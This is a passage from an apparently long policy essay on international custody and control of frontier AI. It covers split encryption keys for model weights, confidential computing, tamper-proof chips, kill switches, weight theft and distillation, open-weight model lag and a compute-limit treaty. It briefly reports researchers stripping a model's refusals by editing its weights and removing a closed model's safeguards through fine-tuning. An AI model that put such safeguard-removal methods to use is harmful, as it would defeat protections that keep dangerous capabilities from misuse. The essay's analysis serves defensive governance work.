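If A and C compare their points, they see that the line rises by 26 over two steps, or 13 per step. Going back one step from A's point gives the secret, 55 − 13 = 42. A alone knows only that the line passes through 55 at *x* = 1. A line of any slope can pass through that point, and each slope gives a different secret. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, so a single share does not narrow down the possibilities.

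For nine founders and a threshold of six, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine:

*y = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵*

The five numbers *a₁* to *a₅* are random, and each founder gets one point. Five founders who pool their points still learn nothing about the secret.

The project should split the encryption key rather than the weights. In Shamir's method, every share is as large as the secret being split. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so splitting the weights would produce nine two-terabyte files, and nine more after every update. A common type of key is 32 bytes long. If the project splits the key, it can encrypt the weights once, store copies of the encrypted file in several countries and give each founder a 32-byte share.

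Cutting the file into nine pieces would be worse still. If one founder lost its piece, the model would be missing those weights. Eight founders together would have most of the weights in readable form, and might be able to repair the rest with further training.

The founders can generate the key jointly so that nobody sees all of it. But as with any deposit of weights, they would struggle to confirm that the company that trained the model had deleted its own copies.

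### Six to unlock, four to block

Two-thirds of nine is six, so any six founders could unlock the model. Any four could prevent this by refusing, because only five would be left. The Five Eyes countries would need one more founder to unlock it, and the four chip-supply countries could block it if they all refused.

The United States is one of nine founders. The other eight could unlock the model without it, even if two of them refused, and it would need three of them as allies to block access. If three founders lost their shares, the other six could still recover the key, but a fourth loss would make the file permanently unreadable.

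The United States might well reject a rule that let its allies open the model without its consent. The project could give it a veto by splitting the key into two halves, both needed to open the model. The United States would hold one half, and the remaining eight governments would share the second so that any five of them could recover it. Unlocking the model would still take six governments, but the United States would always be one of them. The allies would then lose their protection if the United States withdrew, because they could not open the model without it.

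A share of the key does not guarantee a supply of the model either. If the United States stopped a founder's access, that founder could not use its share without the help of five others, a copy of the encrypted file and enough chips to run the model. One of Belfield's licensed national operators would be much better placed to keep using the model, because it would have its own copy of the weights. States outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get API access but no share of the key.

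### Votes give the United States more power than the key does

In the Forethought plan, a country's votes depend on its equity. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and the project reserves 10% for all countries in good standing. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries can vote.

A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States can decide those alone. Major decisions, including choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing weights and amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. In his summary of the plan, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need the support of five other founders. The draft treaty omits this condition.

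The draft does not specify whether non-voting equity counts towards the total used to calculate vote shares, and this could matter a great deal. If companies bought all of the 23% and votes were counted over the remaining 77%, the United States would have 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes, just above the two-thirds needed to make every major decision alone. This is an inference from the percentages, as MacAskill does not discuss the case.

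| Equity counted in the vote | US share | Enough for a major decision under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100%, including equity that carries no vote | 52% | No |
| 77%: companies hold the 23% that is for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| 67%: as above, and non-members in good standing do not vote either | 77.6% | Yes |

In the second case, the American share would fall below two-thirds if states bought more than one percentage point of the equity on sale. But because the equity goes on sale in stages, the United States could hold more than two-thirds at the start, when the project chooses its developer. It could also use that majority to amend the treaty.

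Intelsat's rule avoided this weakness because the United States needed a fixed amount of support from other members, however many votes it held itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions. The draft treaty might give them no such influence, so it needs to restore the founders' condition.

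The key has the opposite problem. The other eight founders could unlock the model but could never win a vote to do so, since the United States always has at least 52% of the vote. They would presumably respect the vote in normal times, but probably not if the United States had just seized the data centres.

### A model in use is no longer locked

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a data centre has to decrypt them to run the model, because its chips need the actual numbers. Cryptographers can do some calculations on encrypted data, but their methods are still far too slow for a frontier model.

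Once six founders have sent in their shares, a computer rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into the memory of many chips. The weights stay there as long as the service runs, which may be months. During training they are in memory for the whole run and change at every step.

The founders therefore control when the model is first unlocked, but the building's operator has the readable weights from then on. If the operator copies the weights or the rebuilt key, it no longer needs the founders' permission to use that model. Encrypting the next model with a new key would not protect this one. MacAskill's plan puts half the computers in the United States, the country the encryption is meant to restrain.

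### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing could keep a state's jobs private on a shared machine and also hide the weights from the operator. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the operator's software never has, and prevents the operator from altering that memory. A signed record, called an attestation, shows what is running.

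Attestation would work well with a divided key. Each founder's computer could check the signed record and release its share of the key only to the protected part of the machine. That part would assemble the key, and no member of staff would see the key or the weights.

How much protection the hardware gives depends on its generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, but leaves the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The links matter because a frontier model is too large for one GPU. JUPITER's chips belong to the same generation. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for the memory and the links, so new data centres should be better protected than existing ones.

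Physical access is a more serious difficulty. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to prove facts about a model and how it has been used. The method is designed for an attacker who controls the host machine, but it assumes that the GPU hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPUs. Excluding them is reasonable for a company worried about a dishonest administrator at its cloud provider, but less so when a government could seize the data centre, because it would have the chips, skilled engineers and plenty of time.

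The founders would also have to trust the manufacturer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) studied the H100's protections and found that Nvidia's lack of openness makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether they would withstand attack. Attestation signatures also depend on the manufacturer's keys. Nvidia is an American company, so eight governments would rely on it to protect the weights from the US government, which might be able to order it to help.

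### Chips that need several governments' approval

A more ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would build enforcement of the agreement into the chips. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip. The second processor could require several governments to sign off on a large training run, or allow a model to be decrypted only on approved devices.

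A supplier could then send a model to chips in another country without letting that country copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards. The supplier could also make this access irrevocable. Of the arrangements considered so far, this one comes closest to giving a state a secure supply while letting the supplier control how the model is used. But nobody has built it, and Petrie and colleagues expect the physical security and the checking software could take several years to develop.

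Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would reduce the need to trust one manufacturer. The device would lock if the processors disagreed, so a hidden flaw in one bloc's processor would not be enough to bypass the other.

Theft of the weights remains the hardest thing to prevent. Aarne and Petrie point out that getting round a limit on training would take a large number of compromised chips, whereas extracting a model may take only one. They propose testing about one in every thousand finished devices thoroughly. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, testing would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if it slipped in only one, the chance would be 0.1%. They also propose cameras, inspectors in the factories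 and random allocation of devices to customers, which would make it harder to get a compromised chip to the right data centre.

### Kill switches

MacAskill does not say how many founders must agree to use a kill switch. If one is enough, any founder could halt the whole project during an unrelated dispute. The United States could also shut down the data centres abroad and keep its own running, if its engineers had disconnected the switch at home. If all nine founders must agree, the United States could veto any attempt to use the switch.

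A threshold would avoid both extremes. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) briefly mentions a mechanism that would remotely disable important AI hardware once a set number of parties had signed the order. However, a government that had taken over a data centre could cut its network connection before the order arrived.

An approval that expires would work without a connection. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that lock unless they receive newly signed software about every three months. If renewal required approval from six of the nine founders, any four could stop all the data centres by withholding approval. A government that seized a data centre could still use it until the current approval expired, which is a long time if the model is very capable. Week-long approvals would leave less time for misuse, but a short diplomatic quarrel could then interrupt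 services for everyone.

Governments could also abuse the renewals. A state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of governments, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when governments can't agree on new ones. They also warn that if states decide by vote, a large enough group could pass rules against one country, for example by slowing down the type of chip it uses most. They therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto.

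MacAskill acknowledges in footnotes to a Forethought piece that the United States might not accept kill switches. He suggests as an alternative that each founding country own a fraction of the GPUs and be able to destroy only its own. No country could then disable another's GPUs, but the United States could keep its half running even if the others destroyed theirs.

Any version of the kill switch would disable chips without deleting stolen weights, so a government that had already extracted the model could run it elsewhere. The United States, which has most of the world's GPU capacity, could most easily find other chips. The other founders' best protection might be their own ability to unlock the model. If they kept copies of the encrypted file and enough working chips, the United States would not be the only government with AGI after a US takeover.

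### Do more members mean more leaks?

A common objection to multinational projects is that each new member adds buildings that spies could enter and people who could leak the weights. Forethought lists this as a disadvantage compared with a project run by the United States alone. Bostrom also considers security a difficulty for an international project, particularly if its staff came from nearly 200 countries.

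Whether the objection is right depends on whether the weights are in storage or in use. Suppose a spy agency has a 10% chance of success against each of nine founders, and that success against one does not affect its chances against the others. It must succeed against at least six to steal the key to the stored weights, and the chance of that is about 1 in 16,000. But if all nine countries run the model, the agency needs to succeed at only one site, and the chance is about 61%. The real chances would not be independent, since the founders would probably use similar equipment and software, but having nine members would still make the stored weights safer and the weights in use more exposed.

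One reply, suggested by Forethought, is that a few founding members could have full access to the technology while later members have less. The Five Eyes countries also have long experience of sharing secrets, although the plan adds four states outside that group.

Another reply is that the alternative to a joint project may be several private companies each keeping a frontier model, rather than one well-guarded American project. Spies would then have several targets, and the companies may not be able to protect them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report which found that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. A joint project could provide that help and replace several targets with one. *Should there be just one western AGI project* says that centralising development would probably make it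 harder for China to steal weights, but might also lead China to try harder.

These replies are fairly convincing against the comparison with private companies, but less convincing against the comparison with a purely American project. The founders could reduce the risk by running the model at only two or three sites. But each host would then hold a larger share of the working chips, and founders without a site would have to trust the hosts more.

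## Theft, leaks and open-weight models

Guards, split keys and sealed chips protect only particular copies of a model. They cannot stop people from using a copy made earlier or training an equally capable model. Both problems are milder for custodians of uranium, because a thief has to move heavy cylinders and few states can enrich uranium themselves.

### Copying a model in 15 minutes

A model with one trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit network link carries 10 billion bits a second, so it can copy the file in just over 13 minutes. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The same link would copy it in about 21 minutes.

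Inspectors at a uranium bank can rule out a theft by counting the cylinders and finding them all there. The same check doesn't work for model weights in a data centre, because copying a file leaves the original in place with its digital fingerprint unchanged. Inspectors might find a large transfer in the network logs, but a thief who controls the network might be able to edit them. Recovering a stolen cylinder ends that theft, whereas deleting a stolen file does not remove any other copies.

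Because the file is so large, a custodian can slow its theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, described limits of this kind when it strengthened its security in May 2025. An answer of 500 words is only about 3 kilobytes, so a service that sends 3.6 million answers a day needs about 1 megabit a second. A thief limited to that rate would need about three months to take the one-terabyte file. But a busier service needs a higher limit, and an employee could avoid the network by carrying the file out on a portable drive.

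The thief would also need chips to run the model. Tom's Hardware reports two recommended set-ups for Kimi K3, one with at least eight Nvidia GB300 GPUs and another with 64 or more AI chips. Most individuals could not afford either, but many governments and companies could.

### Theft

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The best-known leak happened in 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. Apparently one recipient passed the file on, without any break-in. Belfield's licensed national operators could leak weights in the same way.

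Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
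| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations |

Developers do not publish which security level they reach, as the speaker notes in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 standard would stop a state that specifically targeted the company, which suggests that it reached about SL3 at best. That evidence is more than a year old and covers one company. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is still turning SL5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

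An international bank would probably need SL5 from its first day. If it held the best models of several developers, it would be a priority target for every large intelligence agency. The bank could come close to SL5 by keeping weights on machines with no network connection, but then nobody could use the models remotely.

### Imitation

A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

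Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its account records. If its figures are right, distillation is hard to block because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. A limit on each user would have to be very strict to catch these accounts.

Distillation gives away less of a model than theft does. The imitator still needs chips and a reasonably capable model of its own to start from, and may pick up some skills better than others. Gomes lists watermarks and model fingerprints among the countermeasures, but these mostly help trace an imitation afterwards.

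The more people an AI bank serves, the more answers it gives rivals to train their own models on. MAGIC, the proposed sole developer, would give them very little to train on because it would share only vetted scientific results.

### Independent development and open release

In the third route, another developer trains a model with similar abilities and publishes the weights. This involves no theft, and the custodian could lose its exclusivity even if it did nothing wrong.

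The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws in software. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early (noze, *GLM-5.3*).

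Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the results. One test used known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April, managed 56. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing its weights, and the edited model could still do most of its normal tasks.

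Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but Epoch AI's own test supports the main finding. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

Independent developers can also benefit from leaked know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that training methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. Even if a bank guarded the weights perfectly, a former employee could tell a rival how to produce a similar model.

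### How far behind are open-weight models?

An exclusive deposit of model weights is worth less the sooner anyone can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated this delay in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

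The "not clearly better" standard is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested open models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. The models also attacked simulated company networks, and one of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

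On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
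| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with a closed model from six months earlier in general ability, and with Opus 4.6 in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the narrowing that AISI found may not have continued. GLM-5.3 nearly matched a four-month-old model in Anthropic's browser test, but that test covers only one kind of task.

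These estimates may be too low, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. CAISI's results are consistent with that. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private one, which Z.ai could not have tuned GLM-5.2 for, they scored 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight.

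Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides part of their lead. But AISI may have slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so its results are little evidence of whether an attack would succeed against a well-guarded company.

The best open-weight developer matters more than the average one, because a single release is enough to make a capability widely available. On 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented a joint British and American test of Moonshot's model. The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Any reassurance from that result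 lasted about a month, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

A downloaded model may still be too large for most people to run. In a Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below the top model on a general index. But this restriction weakens with time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on a consumer GPU catch up with the frontier within about a year.

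### What exclusive custody would buy

Suppose an international body takes the only copy of the world's best model on 1 January, and developers outside continue as before. By Epoch AI's two standards, anyone could download a comparable model by early May or early July. If public tests understate the gap by half, the date would be about the end of August. After that, the body's custody of the original would no longer keep others from getting similar capabilities.

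The body could stay some months ahead by taking in each new frontier model as it appeared, provided that every leading developer kept depositing. A single developer could end that lead by refusing and publishing its weights instead.

Strict custody might also lengthen the lag. If open developers rely heavily on answers from closed models, losing those answers would slow them down. Nobody seems to know by how much, and Z.ai's practice environments for hacking show that developers can build some dangerous skills directly. It is safer to assume that exclusive custody of one model provides only months of delay unless governments also restrict training elsewhere.

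Published methods and open models make each later attempt to replace confiscated model weights easier. By contrast, if the IAEA took a state's only stock of enriched uranium, the state would need a working enrichment plant to replace it, and progress in other countries would not make that plant any cheaper.

### The case against restricting weights

Gomes argues that restrictions may reduce safety if governments offer no alternative. People who lose access to a model may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in countries with weaker rules, where regulators can see less of what they do.

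He has some evidence for this kind of displacement. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. DeepSeek built its R1 model despite American limits on chip exports and published the weights.

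But these examples concern chips and office rules, so they are indirect evidence about weights. They show that some people get round restrictions, but not how many others give up. A ban that most users obeyed could still reduce total misuse.

Gomes also points out that closed models can be tampered with. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. However, OpenAI can close the loophole for every user at once, whereas Z.ai cannot change copies of GLM-5.3 that other people have already downloaded.

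Open models appeal to states worried about being cut off because the provider cannot change or withdraw them, which AISI counts among their benefits. A ministry with the weights and enough chips has a form of assured access without applying to a Director General or relying on a supplier that could later refuse. Restricting open weights would therefore take away the nearest thing many states already have to a fuel bank.

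Gomes would keep weights available and put the controls in the chips, using hardware that reports or limits what it runs. That might eventually combine access with control, but it relies partly on sealed devices that Petrie and colleagues proposed and nobody has built. Existing chips would also keep running open models without those devices.

### Why a few months can matter

The main reply is that a delay is useful even if everyone eventually gets the ability. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable.

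In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the fixes already existed, and users were exposed only because they had not yet received the updates. A few extra months would be ample time to deliver an update to most people. The extra time would help less with equipment that owners rarely update, such as old industrial machines, and perhaps less still in biology, where a new vaccine or detection system can take years.

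Delaying attackers' access to a model is also useful only if defenders prepare in the meantime. A body that locked away a capable hacking model would keep it from attackers for some months, but defenders would learn nothing from it unless they had access during that time, as Z.ai's security partners did. Z.ai gave them 11 days, which was probably long enough to find some serious flaws but too short to get most of them fixed on users' machines.

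Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a middle course in which developers release models in stages and open the weights only after showing that the risks are manageable. They stress that nobody can recall a model after its release, so releasing one too early is a permanent mistake.

An international bank could hold a new model for, say, six months, let vetted defenders from every member state use it, and then decide whether to give members the weights. Open developers would often have a similar model by then, so the bank would lose little by releasing the weights. Members would get a secure supply of slightly older models, which is closer to what the uranium bank offers than exclusive custody of frontier models would be. If defenders could not prepare for one of the model's abilities in that time, the bank would have to keep the model longer and would depend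 on outside developers to hold back similar models too.

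## Leaving chips with their owners under inspection

If exclusive custody of a model gains only months, governments could restrict training itself. Owners would not have to hand over anything, but inspectors would check how their chips are used.

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers expect superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) and Scher and colleagues' conference version (July 2026) keep the same limits.

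### What the draft forbids

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval beforehand from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

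The upper limit is the same one MAGIC would impose on everyone but itself, and is a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceed it. People could keep using those models, partly because many of the weights are already public.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

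The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, outside a monitored facility. Few private individuals own that many. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years.

### Finding the chips

Authorities would first compare owners' declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot large sites by their buildings, waste heat and power lines. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs the power supply of a small city. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors also visit aluminium smelters, in case an owner has turned one into a hidden data centre. For smaller clusters, authorities would depend more on interviews, whistleblowers and undercover purchases.

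The plan takes the largest clusters first:

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under the plan's timetable, authorities would register clusters of each size, except the very largest, at about the time those clusters could finish a banned run. That leaves almost no margin for delay. The timetable also conflicts with the draft's text, which gives every member 120 days to locate and consolidate all clusters above the limit. By the plan's own estimate, most members would miss that deadline for the smallest of these clusters.

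Smuggled chips are a bigger gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A state that gathered 100,000 of them in one building would probably be noticed. Groups of 1,000 would be harder to find, and each could finish a banned run in 12 days. An owner could also link several sites of 16 chips over the internet. Ten sites would need 73 days for the same run, on the optimistic assumption that the connections didn't slow them down. The draft counts linked sites as one cluster, but someone has to discover the link. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a post on how to catch such operations.

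### What inspectors may do and what owners keep

A company with a large data centre would keep its chips, its building and its daily operations. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could offer to buy chips, but the draft does not require it.

Before a run between the two limits, the owner would show inspectors all the code and data. Inspectors could read it on site but could not take away any storage device. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. At other times, inspectors would use cameras and power readings, and repeat some declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could require slow cables between chips, which would allow inference but not training. If inspectors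 still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The technical body could veto how chips are used without owning or holding them. It could stop an owner from training a model but could not order the owner to run one for somebody else. Like a fuel bank, the arrangement would concentrate a dangerous resource in a few monitored sites. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

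One clause comes closer to custody by letting the technical body ask for copies of any model from a monitored run, including the finished one. The body would therefore build up a store of weights, but only for testing. Other members would get no access to a model unless its owner agreed.

Nobody would have a duty to supply chips either, so a member could have the technical body's approval and still find no seller. Sales of AI chips between members have a "presumption of approval", while sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial. This gives states a reason to join, but a presumption is weaker than Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, under which the supplier's government promises to grant the export licence.

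### If a host state expels the inspectors

In arms control, "breakout" is when a state stops complying and races to finish before others can react. In this plan, the chips would already be installed, powered and under the state's control. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the state could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit within three hours and repeat GPT-4's training in a little over two days. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in MacAskill's plan, would take almost four months. If inspectors had fitted slow cables, replacing them might add weeks.

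Removing the chips beforehand would gain more time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, cites a construction time of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale. A state that had lost its chips would need at least that long, plus the time to obtain new ones. If governments had also closed the chip factories, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against this because the world would lose the chips' harmless uses.

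International ownership alone would do little to lengthen breakout time, because a seized data centre, unlike the uranium in Oskemen, is ready for use no matter who owns it. Custody would lengthen that time only if the international body kept its chips outside the countries most likely to seize them, or could disable them remotely. The draft's commentary mentions both measures, along with chip approvals that expire, and leaves them as options for states that worry about withdrawal.

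Under the draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either surrender its large clusters or let others disable them. A government that intended to train superintelligence would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb despite sanctions.

The other members would therefore have to enforce the agreement, first with sanctions and as a last resort with sabotage or air strikes on data centres. A small state might well believe such a threat, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Each could also block the Council from ordering a short-notice inspection or finding a violation, since both decisions require consensus. The draft relies on the two countries' spies to make up for this, but intelligence can only reveal a violation, and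 members would then have to respond outside the Council.

Force can also end the inspections it is meant to support, as the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites did. An air strike would destroy many of the chips in a data centre, but the government could hide any that were left.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A future run is then worth more in today's terms:

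*equivalent compute today = compute used × 3^(years from now)*

After three years the multiplier is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A run of 10^24 FLOP, just within the limit, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. That is more than the estimated training compute for GPT-4 and well above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

To hold ability constant, the technical body would have to cut the compute limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the hardware limit from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips. If the body left the hardware limit unchanged, a hidden cluster of 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes it two years.

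Progress may be much faster than that. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match after one year what takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP today. The estimate is tentative, but even a rate between the two estimates would make the limits obsolete within a couple of years. Gains can also arrive all at once, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

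Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Their draft covers research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

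To check compliance, US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Watching so few people seems possible, but useful ideas can come from outside that group, and Scher and colleagues admit that a small team with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

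The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much of this research, a judgment Scher and colleagues based on the models of August 2025. If that no longer holds and running a model can produce better algorithms, inspectors must find out what models are being used for as well as whether the chips are training. Scher and colleagues expect that to be much harder.

An AI bank would have the same difficulty, because better algorithms would make the chips it did not hold more useful, as well as its own.

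### Feasibility and abuse

The most obvious objection is that governments do not want this. The draft cannot work without the United States, and at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

MIRI answers that political will often looks absent until a crisis or a near miss creates it. Governments could also begin with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack power grids, followed by advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of inspection methods. These steps would be useful even without a full agreement. The reply shows that governments could change their minds, but it gives little reason to expect this before better algorithms and smuggling make the plan harder to carry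 out.

Others fear that governments would abuse their powers under the plan, which concentrates computing in supervised buildings and has officials keep track of scientists. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but consider the present course worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers and openness could limit abuse. Their argument is more convincing to readers who think superintelligence is close than to those who expect it in 50 years, who would be accepting surveillance now for a distant benefit.

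States could abuse the agreement against each other too. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so a Japanese company's declarations would reach both governments. A shared data centre could keep its members' records from one another. The draft forbids using a strike as a pretext for conquest, and the Council reviews each strike afterwards, but the United States or China could block an adverse finding about its own strike.

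### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

In September, Norway and Finland called for an international body to oversee AI. Anews reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA. The Dutch government published the joint statement on 22 September with the support of leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the call asks companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess them. The call also asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of ability.

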